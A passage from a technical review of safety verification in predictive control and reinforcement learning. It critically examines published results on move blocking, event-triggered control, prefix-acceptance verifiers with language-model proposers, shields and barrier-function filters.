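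In a second version, the optimiser adds a blocked correction to the stored plan. A correction of zero is always available, so the optimiser starts from a valid plan, can improve it step by step, and can stop early if time runs out.

Makarow and colleagues prove recursive feasibility and asymptotic stability for both versions, including for nonlinear systems. They identify limits in three earlier methods. The method of Cagienard and colleagues depends on a controller designed for linear systems. Another method works for nonlinear systems but requires every plan to end exactly at the target, so fewer starting states have a solution. A third improves the old plan with blocked corrections but lacks a full stability proof.

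The guarantee still depends on a valid first plan and an accurate model.

### Executing several inputs before planning again

Ordinary move blocking does not reduce how often the optimiser runs. *Model predictive control with dynamic move blocking* (Breschi, Formentin and Leva, 2023) considers an optimiser that needs several steps to find a solution. While the optimiser runs, the system executes inputs from the previous plan, and the new plan must begin with those inputs. "Blocked" here means fixed to earlier values, which can differ from one another.

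In their example, the optimiser took three steps and planned six steps ahead. The tracking error was only 1.4 percent higher than with a controller that updated at every step. But the example had no limits on the state, so it did not test whether the method avoids failures.

Breschi and colleagues prove asymptotic stability and limit the extra cost if the fixed part of the plan is short enough compared with the horizon. They do not prove recursive feasibility. They assume a bound on the optimal cost from every permitted state, which implies that a plan exists from each of those states. This assumption fails for the cart at 4 m and speed 3, where no three-second plan avoids the wall.

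Schutz, Vallon and Borrelli (2026), in *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control*, prove safety for a controller that applies one input for M steps before solving its optimization problem again. The plan must satisfy the constraints at every step of the hold, under every disturbance within the stated bounds. At the end of the hold, the system must be able to reach a set in which further M-step holds can keep it safe. If the first problem has a solution, so does every later one, and the system never violates a constraint. The proof covers linear systems, and the online calculation is a single quadratic program.

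Holding each input for longer can increase the room needed to stop. Suppose the cart may not roll backwards and holds each input for two seconds. From 1 m/s, it has to brake at half strength for both seconds and needs 1 m to stop instead of 0.5 m. From 3 m/s, it needs 5 m instead of 4.5 m. Disturbances increase the room needed further because their effects build up between measurements. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025), which introduced the underlying sets, notes that very cautious estimates of the uncertainty can make the safe set small or empty.

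The controller can change the hold length M at the end of any hold during a run. If it uses the largest possible safe sets, every state that is safe with four-step holds is also safe with two-step and one-step holds, because two consecutive two-step holds with the same input make one four-step hold. Three-step holds don't have this guarantee because three does not divide four. The controller can therefore always switch from four steps to two, but it has to check the state before switching from two to four.

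### Planning again only when the state requires it

A fixed schedule does not depend on how well a run is going. An *event-triggered* controller keeps measuring the state and makes a new decision only when a condition is met. In *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation* (2026), the system follows a stored plan until the measured state differs too much from the predicted one. A *self-triggered* controller calculates at each decision when to make the next one, so it does not need to monitor the state in between.

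Suppose the cart follows a stored plan, and wind may push it up to 0.7 m closer to the wall each second. The controller should plan again once the deviation exceeds 1 m. In calm air, an event-triggered controller can follow the plan to the end. A self-triggered one has to assume the worst wind, which could cause a deviation of 1.4 m after two seconds, so it plans again after one second. *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018) notes that self-triggering lets engineers schedule computing and communication in advance, but that its cautious estimates lead to more updates.

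The threshold alone does not make the cart safe, because a deviation just under 1 m at one measurement can reach 1.7 m by the next. The stored plan must therefore always leave at least 1.7 m more than the cart needs to stop. In return, the controller gains some protection against disturbances outside the assumed bounds. In the earlier example with gusts of 2.5 m per second, it would plan again after one second, with 14.5 m left.

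Much of the research on triggering concerns stability, but a stable controller can still let a cart hit a wall on the way to its target. In 2008, Anta and Tabuada developed self-triggered schedules for systems whose equations scale in a regular way. The schedules guarantee asymptotic stability with far less processor time than periodic control. *Robust Self-Triggered Control Approaches Optimizing Sensors Utilization with Asynchronous Measurements* (2025) reduced sensor use by 59 to 74 percent in simulations of linear systems. Its stability guarantees are that the system converges to its target when there are no disturbances and ends up in a bounded region when disturbances are bounded.

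Predictive control can include safety in its constraints. The controller in *Self-Triggered Adaptive Model Predictive Control of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2019) chooses how many planned inputs to apply before it solves the optimization problem again. The proof of recursive feasibility covers bounded disturbances and uncertain model parameters, and requires a terminal set that remains safe under both.

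Barrier functions offer another way, but a trigger designed for stability cannot be reused unchanged. In *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Ong and colleagues (2020) give a counterexample in which the time between updates has no positive lower limit, so no real computer could keep up. A stability trigger tolerates less error as the system nears its target, but the system usually slows down there. At the edge of a safe set, the tolerance can shrink to zero while the system may still be moving fast. Taylor and colleagues design a trigger that preserves safety and guarantees a minimum time between updates.

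The cart example shows why the controller needs slack. At 7 m and speed 3, the barrier condition with α = 1 allows an acceleration of at most −0.17. If the controller applies this value and keeps it constant, the cart violates the condition immediately, because h keeps falling. If it brakes at 0.58, as α = 0.5 requires, the condition for α = 1 remains satisfied for about 1.5 seconds. A self-triggered controller with an exact model could calculate this time in advance.

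*Stability and Safety through Event-Triggered Intermittent Control* (2022) uses a similar reserve to switch a spacecraft's controller off for part of the time. While it is on, the controller steers the system towards a smaller set inside the safe set. It can then switch off and let the spacecraft drift, as long as it switches on again before the spacecraft leaves the safe set. *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025) chooses the next update time so that stability and safety hold until then.

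## What did tests of sequence verification against the alternatives show?

In the published tests, prefix acceptance avoided about 60 percent of solver calls in its main configurations, at an average extra cost of about 2 percent or less, and no executed action broke a constraint. The tests provide much less evidence about whether it beats other methods, because the competing controllers had little chance to save calls. Nearly all the evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ran the algorithm on three energy problems.

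The battery task covers 24 hours of recorded demand, and each hour a controller decides how much to charge or discharge a household battery. The fallback solves a linear program, which is quick. The building task uses CityLearn, which simulates energy management in several buildings with real data. The power-plant task is unit commitment over 48 steps, and its fallback is a mixed-integer solver that takes many seconds per decision.

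The proposal sources included simple rules, neural networks, adversarial programs and six language models not trained for these tasks. The battery rule follows a forecast, and the power-plant rule keeps the current stations running. Regret is a run's extra cost as a fraction of the cost of the fallback, which calls the solver at every step, so a regret of 0.02 means that the run cost 2 percent more than the fallback.

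### Violations with and without the verifier

In the battery task, each language model's prompt included the current charge, the allowed actions, the battery and grid limits, and the forecast. Each model controlled 50 runs without the verifier and 50 with it, at a tolerance of 0.08.

| Language model | Direct runs with violations | Verified runs with violations | Regret, direct | Regret, verified | Call reduction |
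|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 0.421 | 0.068 | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0% | 0.353 | 0.061 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0.349 | 0.032 | 65.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 0% | 0.362 | 0.094 | 61.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | 0% | – | 0.020 | 53.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | 0% | – | 0.032 | 66.7% |

Four of the six models never broke a constraint when they acted directly. For these models, the verifier's hard check made little difference, and the benefit was lower cost. Gemma-4-E4B broke constraints in every direct run, yet behind the verifier it had the lowest regret, along with the lowest call reduction. A poor source can have low regret because the solver makes more of the decisions.

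Adversarial sources, including some with full knowledge of the trusted component, caused no violations either.

The verifier uses the same equations as the test environment, so the absence of violations mainly confirms that the program works as designed. Statistically, 50 runs without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 percent.

Zhou and colleagues also tested an inexact verifier by adding random errors of up to 20 percent of the state range to its predictions. In the battery task, call reduction fell from 63.5 to 44.5 percent, and there were still no violations. This result comes from one task and may not show that an inexact verifier is safe. The results without noise are close to those for the forecast rule, so the noise test may have used that rule, whose proposals were all feasible in the main battery test. If it did, the verifier had no unsafe proposals to accept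 by mistake, and its errors could only make it refuse safe ones. Repeating the test with Gemma-4-12B as the source of proposals would be more informative.

### What the value test adds

To measure the effect of the value test, Zhou and colleagues kept the forecast rule as the source for 100 battery runs and changed only how the controller evaluated cost. The tolerance was 0.04.

| Condition for accepting a prefix | Call reduction | Mean regret | Regret exceeded in 5% of runs |
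|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 100% | 0.4450 | 0.5817 |
| Feasible, and passes the learned value test | 60.4% | 0.0063 | 0.0953 |
| Feasible, and passes the calibrated value test | 37.2% | 0.0002 | 0.0465 |

A call reduction of 100 percent means that the controller never called the solver, so the hard check never rejected a plan from this source. The regret of 0.445 therefore comes from plans that were feasible but wasteful. A shield that checked only feasibility would accept the same plans.

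The paper describes the drop from 0.445 to 0.0002 as three orders of magnitude. The 95 percent confidence interval for the second number runs from −0.005 to 0.006, so the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 75-fold. It is also unclear whether calibration lowered the mean regret. On another set of 100 runs, the learned test without calibration had a regret of 0.0048, with an interval from −0.0006 to 0.0110. Calibration more clearly made bad runs less bad, but it required many more solver calls.

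Any reasonable value test gave most of the improvement. On that second set of runs, a table of costs calculated from the forecast, without any learning, had a regret of 0.0153 and skipped 61.7 percent of calls. A table built from runs of the solver did slightly worse, with a regret of 0.0261.

In the building task, the learned test skipped 81.0 percent of calls with a regret of 0.0156. Calibration lowered the regret to 0.0104, but the test then skipped 57.5 percent of calls. Each version had only 30 runs, and the worst 5 percent of regrets exceeded 0.0848 in both.

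The tolerance affects regret much more in some tasks than in others. In the battery task, raising it from 0.12 to 0.20 increased the median call reduction from 68.8 to 83.0 percent, but also increased median regret from 0.03 to 0.21. In the building task, regret barely changed as the tolerance went from 0.01 to 0.20. An engineer would have to test a range of tolerances on each new system before choosing one.

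Better proposals also save more calls. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a source that proposes the solver's action with probability q and a random feasible action otherwise. As q rose from 0 to 1, call reduction rose from 24 to 90 percent and regret fell from 0.031 to 0.002. Among the six language models, the number of parameters did not predict call reduction.

### When the solver is a weak reference

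Some runs had lower costs than runs that called the solver at every step. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on battery data from one season, in five runs, and tested it on 18 days from another. The network beat the solver on 15 of those days, with a mean regret of −0.137. The forecast rule beat the solver on 12 days, with a mean regret of −0.082.

The paper attributes this to the solver's short-sighted replanning, which longer committed sequences can avoid. That may well be right, but it also means the trusted solver's cost on those days could have been at least 14 percent lower. On days that resembled the training data, prefix acceptance beat the solver half the time.

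### Whole plans and prefixes

Zhou and colleagues compared accepting or refusing a whole plan with cutting it where it stops being worthwhile. They tested both on the battery task, using one neural network that imitates the solver's action sequences.

| What the controller accepts | Call reduction | Regret | Verifier calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | 100% | 0.0227 | 48.0 |
| A prefix, tolerance 0.04 | 86.6% | 0.0081 | 11.4 |
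| A prefix, tolerance 0.40 | 98.0% | 0.0304 | 6.9 |

Prefix acceptance had a regret of 0.0081, compared with 0.0227 for whole-plan acceptance, a factor of 2.8. But prefix acceptance called the solver for 13.4 percent of the steps, while whole-plan acceptance never called it. When a looser tolerance brought the two close to the same number of solver calls, prefix acceptance had the higher regret. The experiment shows that a few solver calls in the right places can reduce regret, but not that prefix acceptance beats whole-plan acceptance for the same solver time. Prefix acceptance needs fewer verifier calls, but these take little compute.

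The whole-plan baseline is based on the safety-augmented neural control of Hose and colleagues. But as the paper describes it, the baseline decides once on the whole sequence, while the original filter decides again after every action, so the comparison does not test the original method.

### How much time the skipped calls saved

The solver accounts for at least 98 percent of the computing time in the power-plant task, so the task is well suited to testing for time savings. Each controller ran 50 times. The speed-ups below are relative to calling the solver at every step.

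| Controller | Mean speed-up per run | Call reduction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix acceptance, Qwen3-8B | 2.96 | 64.3% | 0.021 |
| Prefix acceptance, simple rule | 1.79 | 63.6% | 0.015 |
| Event-triggered control, 24-step window | 1.07 | – | 0.012 |
| Event-triggered control, 48-step window | 0.84 | – | 0.012 |

For Qwen3-8B, total computing time fell by a factor of only 2.02. This differs from the mean speed-up because the mean gives short and long runs equal weight. If one run drops from 10 seconds to 1 and another from 100 to 60, the mean speed-up is 5.8, but the total drops from 110 seconds to 61, a speed-up of 1.8. The total is the more relevant figure for somebody paying for computing time. The mean for Qwen3-8B is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.01 to 4.31, although every run was at least 1.51 times as fast as its reference.

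The two prefix-acceptance rows use different tolerances, 0.15 for the language model and 0.04 for the simple rule. Zhou and colleagues also report both at the same tolerances, measured in total time:

| Tolerance | Simple rule | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.79 | 1.85 |
| 0.08 | 1.78 | 2.03 |
| 0.15 | 1.79 | 2.02 |

The language model helps, but by 3 to 14 percent, not the two-thirds that the headline figures suggest. It also raises the risk of a high-cost run. In the headline test, the worst run with Qwen3-8B cost 15.5 percent more than the reference, compared with 1.8 percent more for the worst run with the simple rule.

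The solver averaged 27.8 seconds per decision in the simple rule's runs and 11.4 seconds in the language model's, although both skipped almost the same share of calls. Their speed-ups, 1.79 and 2.02, could be this close only if the reference runs also differed in length by a factor of about two. Each speed-up is still a valid ratio to its own reference, but the two headline rows do not seem to come from the same conditions.

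If all solver calls took equally long, skipping 64.3 percent of them would make a run 2.8 times as fast. The run was only 2.02 times as fast, which suggests that the skipped calls were shorter than average and the hard ones remained. The pattern was the same in a second power-plant problem, with 100 generators, where the simple rule skipped 67.8 percent of calls and made the run 2.09 times as fast, with a regret of 0.014.

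### Were the competing controllers given a fair chance?

In the battery task, Zhou and colleagues added an artificial delay of up to 200 milliseconds to each solver call. As the delay grew, the speed-up from prefix acceptance with the learned test rose from 1.63 to 2.67, while the speed-ups from event-triggered control and move blocking stayed at about 1.00.

The event-triggered controller's call reduction was zero, however rarely it replanned, because of the test's set-up. The controller followed a stored plan, but producing that plan took one solver call per step, and all of those calls were counted. By contrast, the event-triggered controller in *Adaptive Event-Triggered Model Predictive Coverage Control with Average Update-Rate Regulation* gets a plan of several steps from one optimisation and makes no further solver calls while executing it. A controller like this that executed three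 actions from each plan would skip two-thirds of the calls, about as many as prefix acceptance did, and every action would come from the trusted solver.

A fixed delay per call also cancels the advantage of move blocking, which makes each optimisation smaller without reducing the number of optimisations. The figure of 1.00 is correct for this experiment, but it is weak evidence about a slow solver whose running time depends on the number of free inputs.

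In the power-plant task, Zhou and colleagues also tried giving the solver the proposal as a starting point, known as a *warm start*. This was slower than giving it no proposal, with a speed-up of 0.91. Other researchers have had much more success with methods that leave the final schedule to the solver. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees*, use a language model to fix only a few on/off decisions that it predicts will be stable. The solver then makes the remaining decisions under all the constraints, so any schedule it returns is feasible for the original problem.

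On five test systems, this made the solver 1.7 to 7.3 times as fast. On a 73-bus network, average solving time fell from 1,149 to 172 seconds, and the cost rose by less than 0.4 percent. The choice of which decisions to fix matters, since fixing 10 percent of them at random made the solver 2.6 times slower and raised the cost by 6.1 percent. When demand was less predictable, with random changes of 20 to 40 percent, costs were 3 to 4 percent above the optimum.

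Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment*, combine a warm start with fixing the decisions that a neural network is confident about. They report feasible schedules in every test and much shorter computing times on a simplified network.

These speed-ups are not directly comparable with those for prefix acceptance, because the problems differ and Wang and colleagues count only the solver's time, not the language model's. They still show that a warm start at 0.91 is a weak example of its family of methods. The approaches could also work together, because prefix acceptance reduces the number of solver calls and fixing decisions shortens each one.

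The biggest gap is in the comparison with safety filters. Zhou and colleagues ran no control barrier function, gatekeeper, or shield with a precomputed safe set. Their "unguarded shield" is prefix acceptance without the value test. None of their tasks involves a moving vehicle, so they never tested a case like the cart's, where several harmless-looking actions use up the stopping distance.

Kim and colleagues compared three fallback-based filters on a simulated robot that moves at 2 m/s and brakes at no more than 0.5 m/s² in each direction, so it needs 4 m to stop. They also computed the largest safe set for comparison. Running a prefix verifier in the same test would show how often the verifier accepts a prefix that leaves the fallback without a safe action.

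### Later tests of the same idea

No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026, but two later studies test related ways of skipping decisions. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) trained a small network to imitate a slow planner on 103 simulated control tasks. The controller calls the planner only when the current state looks unlike those the network usually visits. This sped up decisions by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and performance fell by less than 10 percent in three of the four groups of tasks.

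Goh and colleagues tested a controller that calls the planner on a fixed schedule, a useful baseline that the prefix-acceptance tests lack. On one group of tasks, calling the planner at every second step scored 813 points at 14.4 milliseconds per decision. A version of the familiarity rule scored 823 at 12.2 milliseconds, and planning every time scored 820 at 27.3. The fixed schedule therefore achieved most of the time saving without the familiarity rule. On another group, the small network alone succeeded in 87 percent of runs and the planner in 84 percent, so skipping the planner risked little. None of these methods comes with a safety guarantee.

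Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts*, tested a method closer to prefix acceptance. The task is to push a T-shaped block to a target. A model forecasts how nine points on the block will move, and the controller commits to the longest prefix for which the calibrated error limit stays below 32 pixels. A run counts as a violation if the actual error exceeds 32 pixels during an approved step, so a violation means that the forecast failed, not necessarily that an accident occurred.

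The first test of the rule used recorded demonstrations, with a target of at most 10 percent of runs in violation. When calibrated on individual decision points, the rule approved an average of 6.92 of 8 steps, but 29 of 60 runs had a violation. When calibrated on the largest error in each run, it approved 4.03 steps, with 4 violations. This is relevant to the calibrated value test of Zhou and colleagues, who also calibrated on individual states.

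Li and colleagues then let a simple policy control a simulated robot:

| When the controller asks for new actions | Policy calls per 100 actions | Runs with violations, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| After every eight actions | 12.6 | 50 |
| After a prefix calibrated on human demonstrations | 29.0 | 15 |
| After a prefix calibrated on the policy's own runs | 55.1 | 2 |
| When the last observed error exceeds 1 pixel | 50.9 | 1 |

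In the second row, the calibration data came from a different source of actions, and a quarter of the runs had a violation, well above the 10 percent target. Recalibrating on the policy's own runs fixed this but nearly doubled the number of calls. Under each rule tested, between 3 and 8 of the 60 runs completed the task, so we can't tell from this experiment which rule pushes the block best.

The last row is a form of event-triggered control. It did as well as the best prefix rule with slightly fewer calls, but it has to observe the block after every action and reacts only after an error has occurred. With the trigger set at 32 pixels instead of 1, it made 13.1 calls per 100 actions, and 50 of the 60 runs had a violation. A prefix rule is more useful when the controller must commit to actions before it can observe the block again.

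## What changes when the policy is still learning?

A hard runtime check gives the same guarantee while the policy behind it is still learning, but it affects what the policy learns. In reinforcement learning, a policy has to try actions with unknown results, and many of the early ones are bad. Suppose an untrained cart starts 10 m from the wall at speed 3 and picks accelerations at random from −1, 0 and 1. Five of the nine possible acceleration sequences for the first two seconds make a collision unavoidable.

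### Few failures on average, or none

*Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises the expected reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the number of crashes per run, within a limit. A limit of 0.01 crashes per run still permits about 1,000 crashes in 100,000 training runs. *Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), introduced in 2017, tries to keep every policy within the limit during training by solving a constrained optimisation problem at each update. Other methods aim only for a final policy that meets the limit, and may exceed it during training.

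These methods need no model of the system, because the policy learns about danger from experience. They are therefore useful where a failure does little harm. But *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that they cannot prove safety and that most implementations allow some violations.

*Provably safe reinforcement learning* puts a hard check, such as a shield or a barrier condition, between the policy and the system. The check prevents all failures during and after training, as long as the model covers everything the real system can do. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sort these methods by how they handle unsafe actions.

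### Which action gets the credit?

A learning algorithm updates the policy from records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If the check changes the action, the designer has to decide which action to record.

*Masking* avoids the question because it lets the policy choose only from the safe actions, as a pre-shield does, so the chosen action is also the executed one. Suppose the cart's policy gives accelerating a probability of 0.5, coasting 0.3 and braking 0.2. At 10 m and speed 3, accelerating is unsafe, so the mask sets its probability to zero and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, which is harder to compute when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the full range of actions to a safe box with the same centre. This would not work for the cart at 7 m, where coasting is unsafe, because any range centred on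 zero includes coasting.

*Replacement* executes a different safe action, either the fallback's or a random one. If the policy proposes coasting at 7 m and the fallback brakes, the cart ends up at 4.5 m with speed 2. The learner can credit this result to coasting, which correctly describes what happens when it proposes coasting behind this check, or to braking, which correctly describes the cart. Crediting braking violates an assumption of *on-policy* algorithms, that the recorded actions came from the current policy. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that the policy did not choose. The learner can also credit the proposed action but subtract a penalty from the reward.

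*Projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposal. The choice of what to record is the same as for replacement. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) analyse a further problem, *action aliasing*, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. At 7 m, the predictive safety filter changes accelerations of 0, 0.5 and 1 to −1/6, so all three earn the same reward. If the best action is −0.5, the reward doesn't push a policy that proposes 0 towards braking, because a slightly lower proposal earns the same reward.

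Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, an accurate estimate of future reward is the same for all unsafe proposals that the filter maps to the same safe action. In the second, the learner differentiates through the filter and gets a derivative of zero across those proposals. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. In their experiments, this aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, though suitable remedies could eliminate the difference.

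The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 1, the cart's penalty at 7 m would be 1.36 for proposing full acceleration and 0.03 for proposing to coast, so the learner can tell which way to change its proposal. A policy that proposes only safe actions incurs no penalty, so the best safe policy's return is not reduced. Using a fixed fallback creates the same aliasing problem, since every refused proposal leads to the same result.

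### A benchmark of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. All three methods used the same safe set, computed in advance for bounded disturbances. The researchers trained each combination of method and learning algorithm ten times.

The differences between the methods were clearer on the quadrotor task. The table shows mean reward after training for three of the five algorithms, and values closer to zero are better. PPO is on-policy and TD3 is off-policy.

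| Method | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Random safe replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Random safe replacement, with penalty | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Fallback replacement, with penalty | −0.31 | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Projection, with penalty | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.22 |

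No checked policy violated safety. Without a check, the violation rate was 94 percent for continuous PPO and 95 percent for TD3. Discrete PPO matched the best reward in its column without a check and also had no violations, so the check made no difference to its final safety.

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average and that a penalty helped, but the results varied considerably. Masking did best with TD3, and for continuous PPO the differences between most methods are no larger than the spread between runs.

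Crediting the wrong action has a much clearer effect. When discrete PPO with random replacement credited the executed action instead of the proposed one, its reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the check changed 82 percent of its actions instead of 2 percent. The same change made almost no difference with TD3.

Projection also intervened more often. With SAC, another off-policy algorithm, it changed 52 percent of actions, compared with 5 percent for random replacement. Projection moves an action only to the edge of what is safe, which leaves little room at the next step, as when the cart brakes gently at 7 m. Small numerical errors at the edge can also leave the projection without a solution, so Krasowski and colleagues suggest keeping a fallback available. Both tasks are small, and it is unclear whether the ranking holds for more complex systems.

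### Does a filter limit what the policy can learn?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering a learner's actions need not lower the performance it can eventually reach, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. With a perfect filter, which uses the largest safe set, the best policy trained behind it achieves as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

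The proof compares the actions the system can execute. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. A learner behind it can therefore cause any safe action but no unsafe one, so it has the same options as the best safe policy. If a policy's expected return is within ε of the best achievable behind the filter, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided the filter stays in place after training.

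The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. It also assumes an algorithm that would converge on an ordinary problem of this type, under conditions such as sufficient exploration. It does not cover how long learning takes, so it does not rule out aliasing slowing a learner down or trapping it at a poor policy.

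The filter's permissiveness matters because a policy cannot learn the value of actions that the filter always blocks. If the cart's filter assumes half-strength brakes, the policy cannot learn what reward it could get by going within 9 m of the wall at speed 3.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, using a small car with two driven wheels. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle without crossing a wall. One of the two filters used a neural network to judge whether a state was safe. The other, like model predictive shielding, simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback. The fallback was learned, and the simulation ran for up to 100 steps.

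Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The neural filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with CPO or with an unfiltered learner whose runs ended at the first violation. Policies trained with either filter had returns at least as high as those from both alternatives, and on the circle task the simulating filter gave a clearly higher return.

Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiments are better evidence for the practical advice than for the theorem. The comparison with CPO is also uneven, because CPO's network had 64 units per layer and the others had 256. CPO learned more slowly but eventually matched the filtered policies on the goal task. On the circle task, it did not match the best filtered policy.

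### Taking the filter away

A filter can be too slow for a robot's onboard computer, or may need information available only in simulation. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore use a control barrier function during training and try to remove it afterwards. The filter corrects each unsafe action, and an extra reward term favours proposed actions that meet the barrier condition and need little correction.

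They trained policies to steer a simulated point past obstacles to a goal, then tested each in 1,000 new arrangements.

| Used in training | Success with filter kept | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. It may have learned to rely on the filter to avoid obstacles. Adding the safety reward fixed most of this, and the resulting policy did almost as well without the filter as with it. The difference between 92.7 and 91.9 percent is too small to show that filtering during training improves the final policy. With random disturbances, the gap widened to 91.7 against 87.6 percent, which is better evidence that the combination helps. The filter's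 more obvious benefit is preventing violations during training.

The simulated point sets its velocity directly and can stop at once, so this is the kind of easy test that Kim criticises. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot. It avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed 30 cm steps on which an ordinary policy stumbled. It had no runtime filter, so it lacked the guarantee that a filter provides. Even in the simple point task, the best unfiltered policy failed in 7.3 percent of tests.

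### When the trigger is learned

A hard check needs a model to predict where an action leads. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) instead estimates each proposed action's risk. This is the probability of eventual failure if the system takes that action and then follows a backup policy, with later failures counting for less. The backup takes over if this risk exceeds the risk of using the backup immediately by more than a threshold. For example, with a threshold of 5 percentage points, the backup takes over if coasting has an estimated risk of 8 percent and the backup 1 percent.

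For training purposes, the run ends when the backup takes over, with a reward of −1. The learner gets no credit for what the backup does next, so it cannot gain reward by relying on it. This matters because the final policy is meant to run without interventions.

If training gets within ε of the best possible return on this modified task, that policy's failure probability, again discounted over time, is at most the backup's plus ε. This bound requires that the estimate and the backup together meet a condition Wagener and colleagues call admissibility, and that the backup be safe with high probability from the starting state.

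The bound is useful only if the policy is optimised very accurately. Suppose each step earns a reward of up to 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the largest possible return is 100. A policy within 1 percent of that maximum could have ε = 1. The bound on its failure probability would then be 1 plus the backup's risk, which guarantees nothing. To add no more than one percentage point of risk, ε must be at most 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of the largest return.

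Apart from ε, the loss in performance is also limited to at most 2P/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and P is the probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention. With γ = 0.99 and P = 5 percent, this limit is 10 out of a possible 100. In simulated robot tasks, the method had far fewer unsafe training runs than standard constrained methods, but it did not rule them out.

### Learning behind a verifier of whole sequences

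None of these studies trains a policy with a verifier that approves several proposed actions at once, but their results for single actions suggest some of the difficulties of doing so.

If the verifier executes only the first few actions of a proposal, the learner doesn't observe the results of the rest. From 10 m, the cart's verifier executes only the first second of both "coast four times" and "coast once, then accelerate three times", so the two proposals have the same outcome. Crediting only the executed actions would be accurate but wouldn't teach the policy to propose longer acceptable sequences, which save the most solver calls. Penalizing each refused action would help, but a source that can choose the length of its proposals could avoid the penalty by proposing one action at a time.

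The verifier also has to identify which action was the mistake. If it checks only for collisions, it rejects coasting in the fourth second, even though the mistake came two seconds earlier. If it checks whether states are recoverable, the first action it rejects is the one that would have made the collision unavoidable.

The value test could stop a policy from becoming better than the fallback. Suppose the fallback would finish the task at a cost of 100. A prefix with a cost of 30 leads to a state from which the fallback would add 80 but the learned policy only 50. With a tolerance of 4 percent, the test rejects the prefix because 30 + 80 = 110 exceeds 104, although the learned policy would finish at a total cost of 80. The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires the filter to pass every safe action. Training with only the hard check would avoid this problem,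 but it would also remove the limit on regret.

A calibrated value test would need new data as the policy changes, because each update makes the policy a different source of actions. In the block-pushing experiment of Li and colleagues, calibration on a different source of actions missed its target. Recalibrating after each update would also change which prefixes pass, which would violate the theorem's assumption that the filter is fixed.

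## What can be verified when there is no exact model?

Without an exact model, a verifier can still prove narrow facts, for example that a command is well formed, but it can only estimate whether an action will work as intended. No equation predicts whether a wet cup will slip from a gripper, or whether a colleague will change a file that a software agent is about to edit. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 verifiers for robots and found that verdicts become less trustworthy as they become easier to produce and more frequent. A formal rule can guarantee safety, but only if its criteria, state estimate and dynamics model are right. A neural network can judge almost anything, but the quality of its verdict depends on how well it generalises beyond its training data. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction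 between simulators. Engineers can state the conditions under which a simulator built from physical equations is valid, while a learned simulator depends on its training data.

### Scoring a robot's actions before it moves

A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that reads camera images and a written instruction and outputs a *chunk* of future actions, often 5 to 50. Running the model takes a fifth of a second or more, so many robots execute a whole chunk before running the model again. The policy gets no new images during that time, so if the gripper misses a cup, the arm finishes the chunk as if it were holding one.

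*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) checks each chunk before the robot executes any of it. Its network takes the instruction, the images, the arm's position and five proposed actions as input. It outputs the probability that the chunk is valid and an estimate of how good the chunk is.

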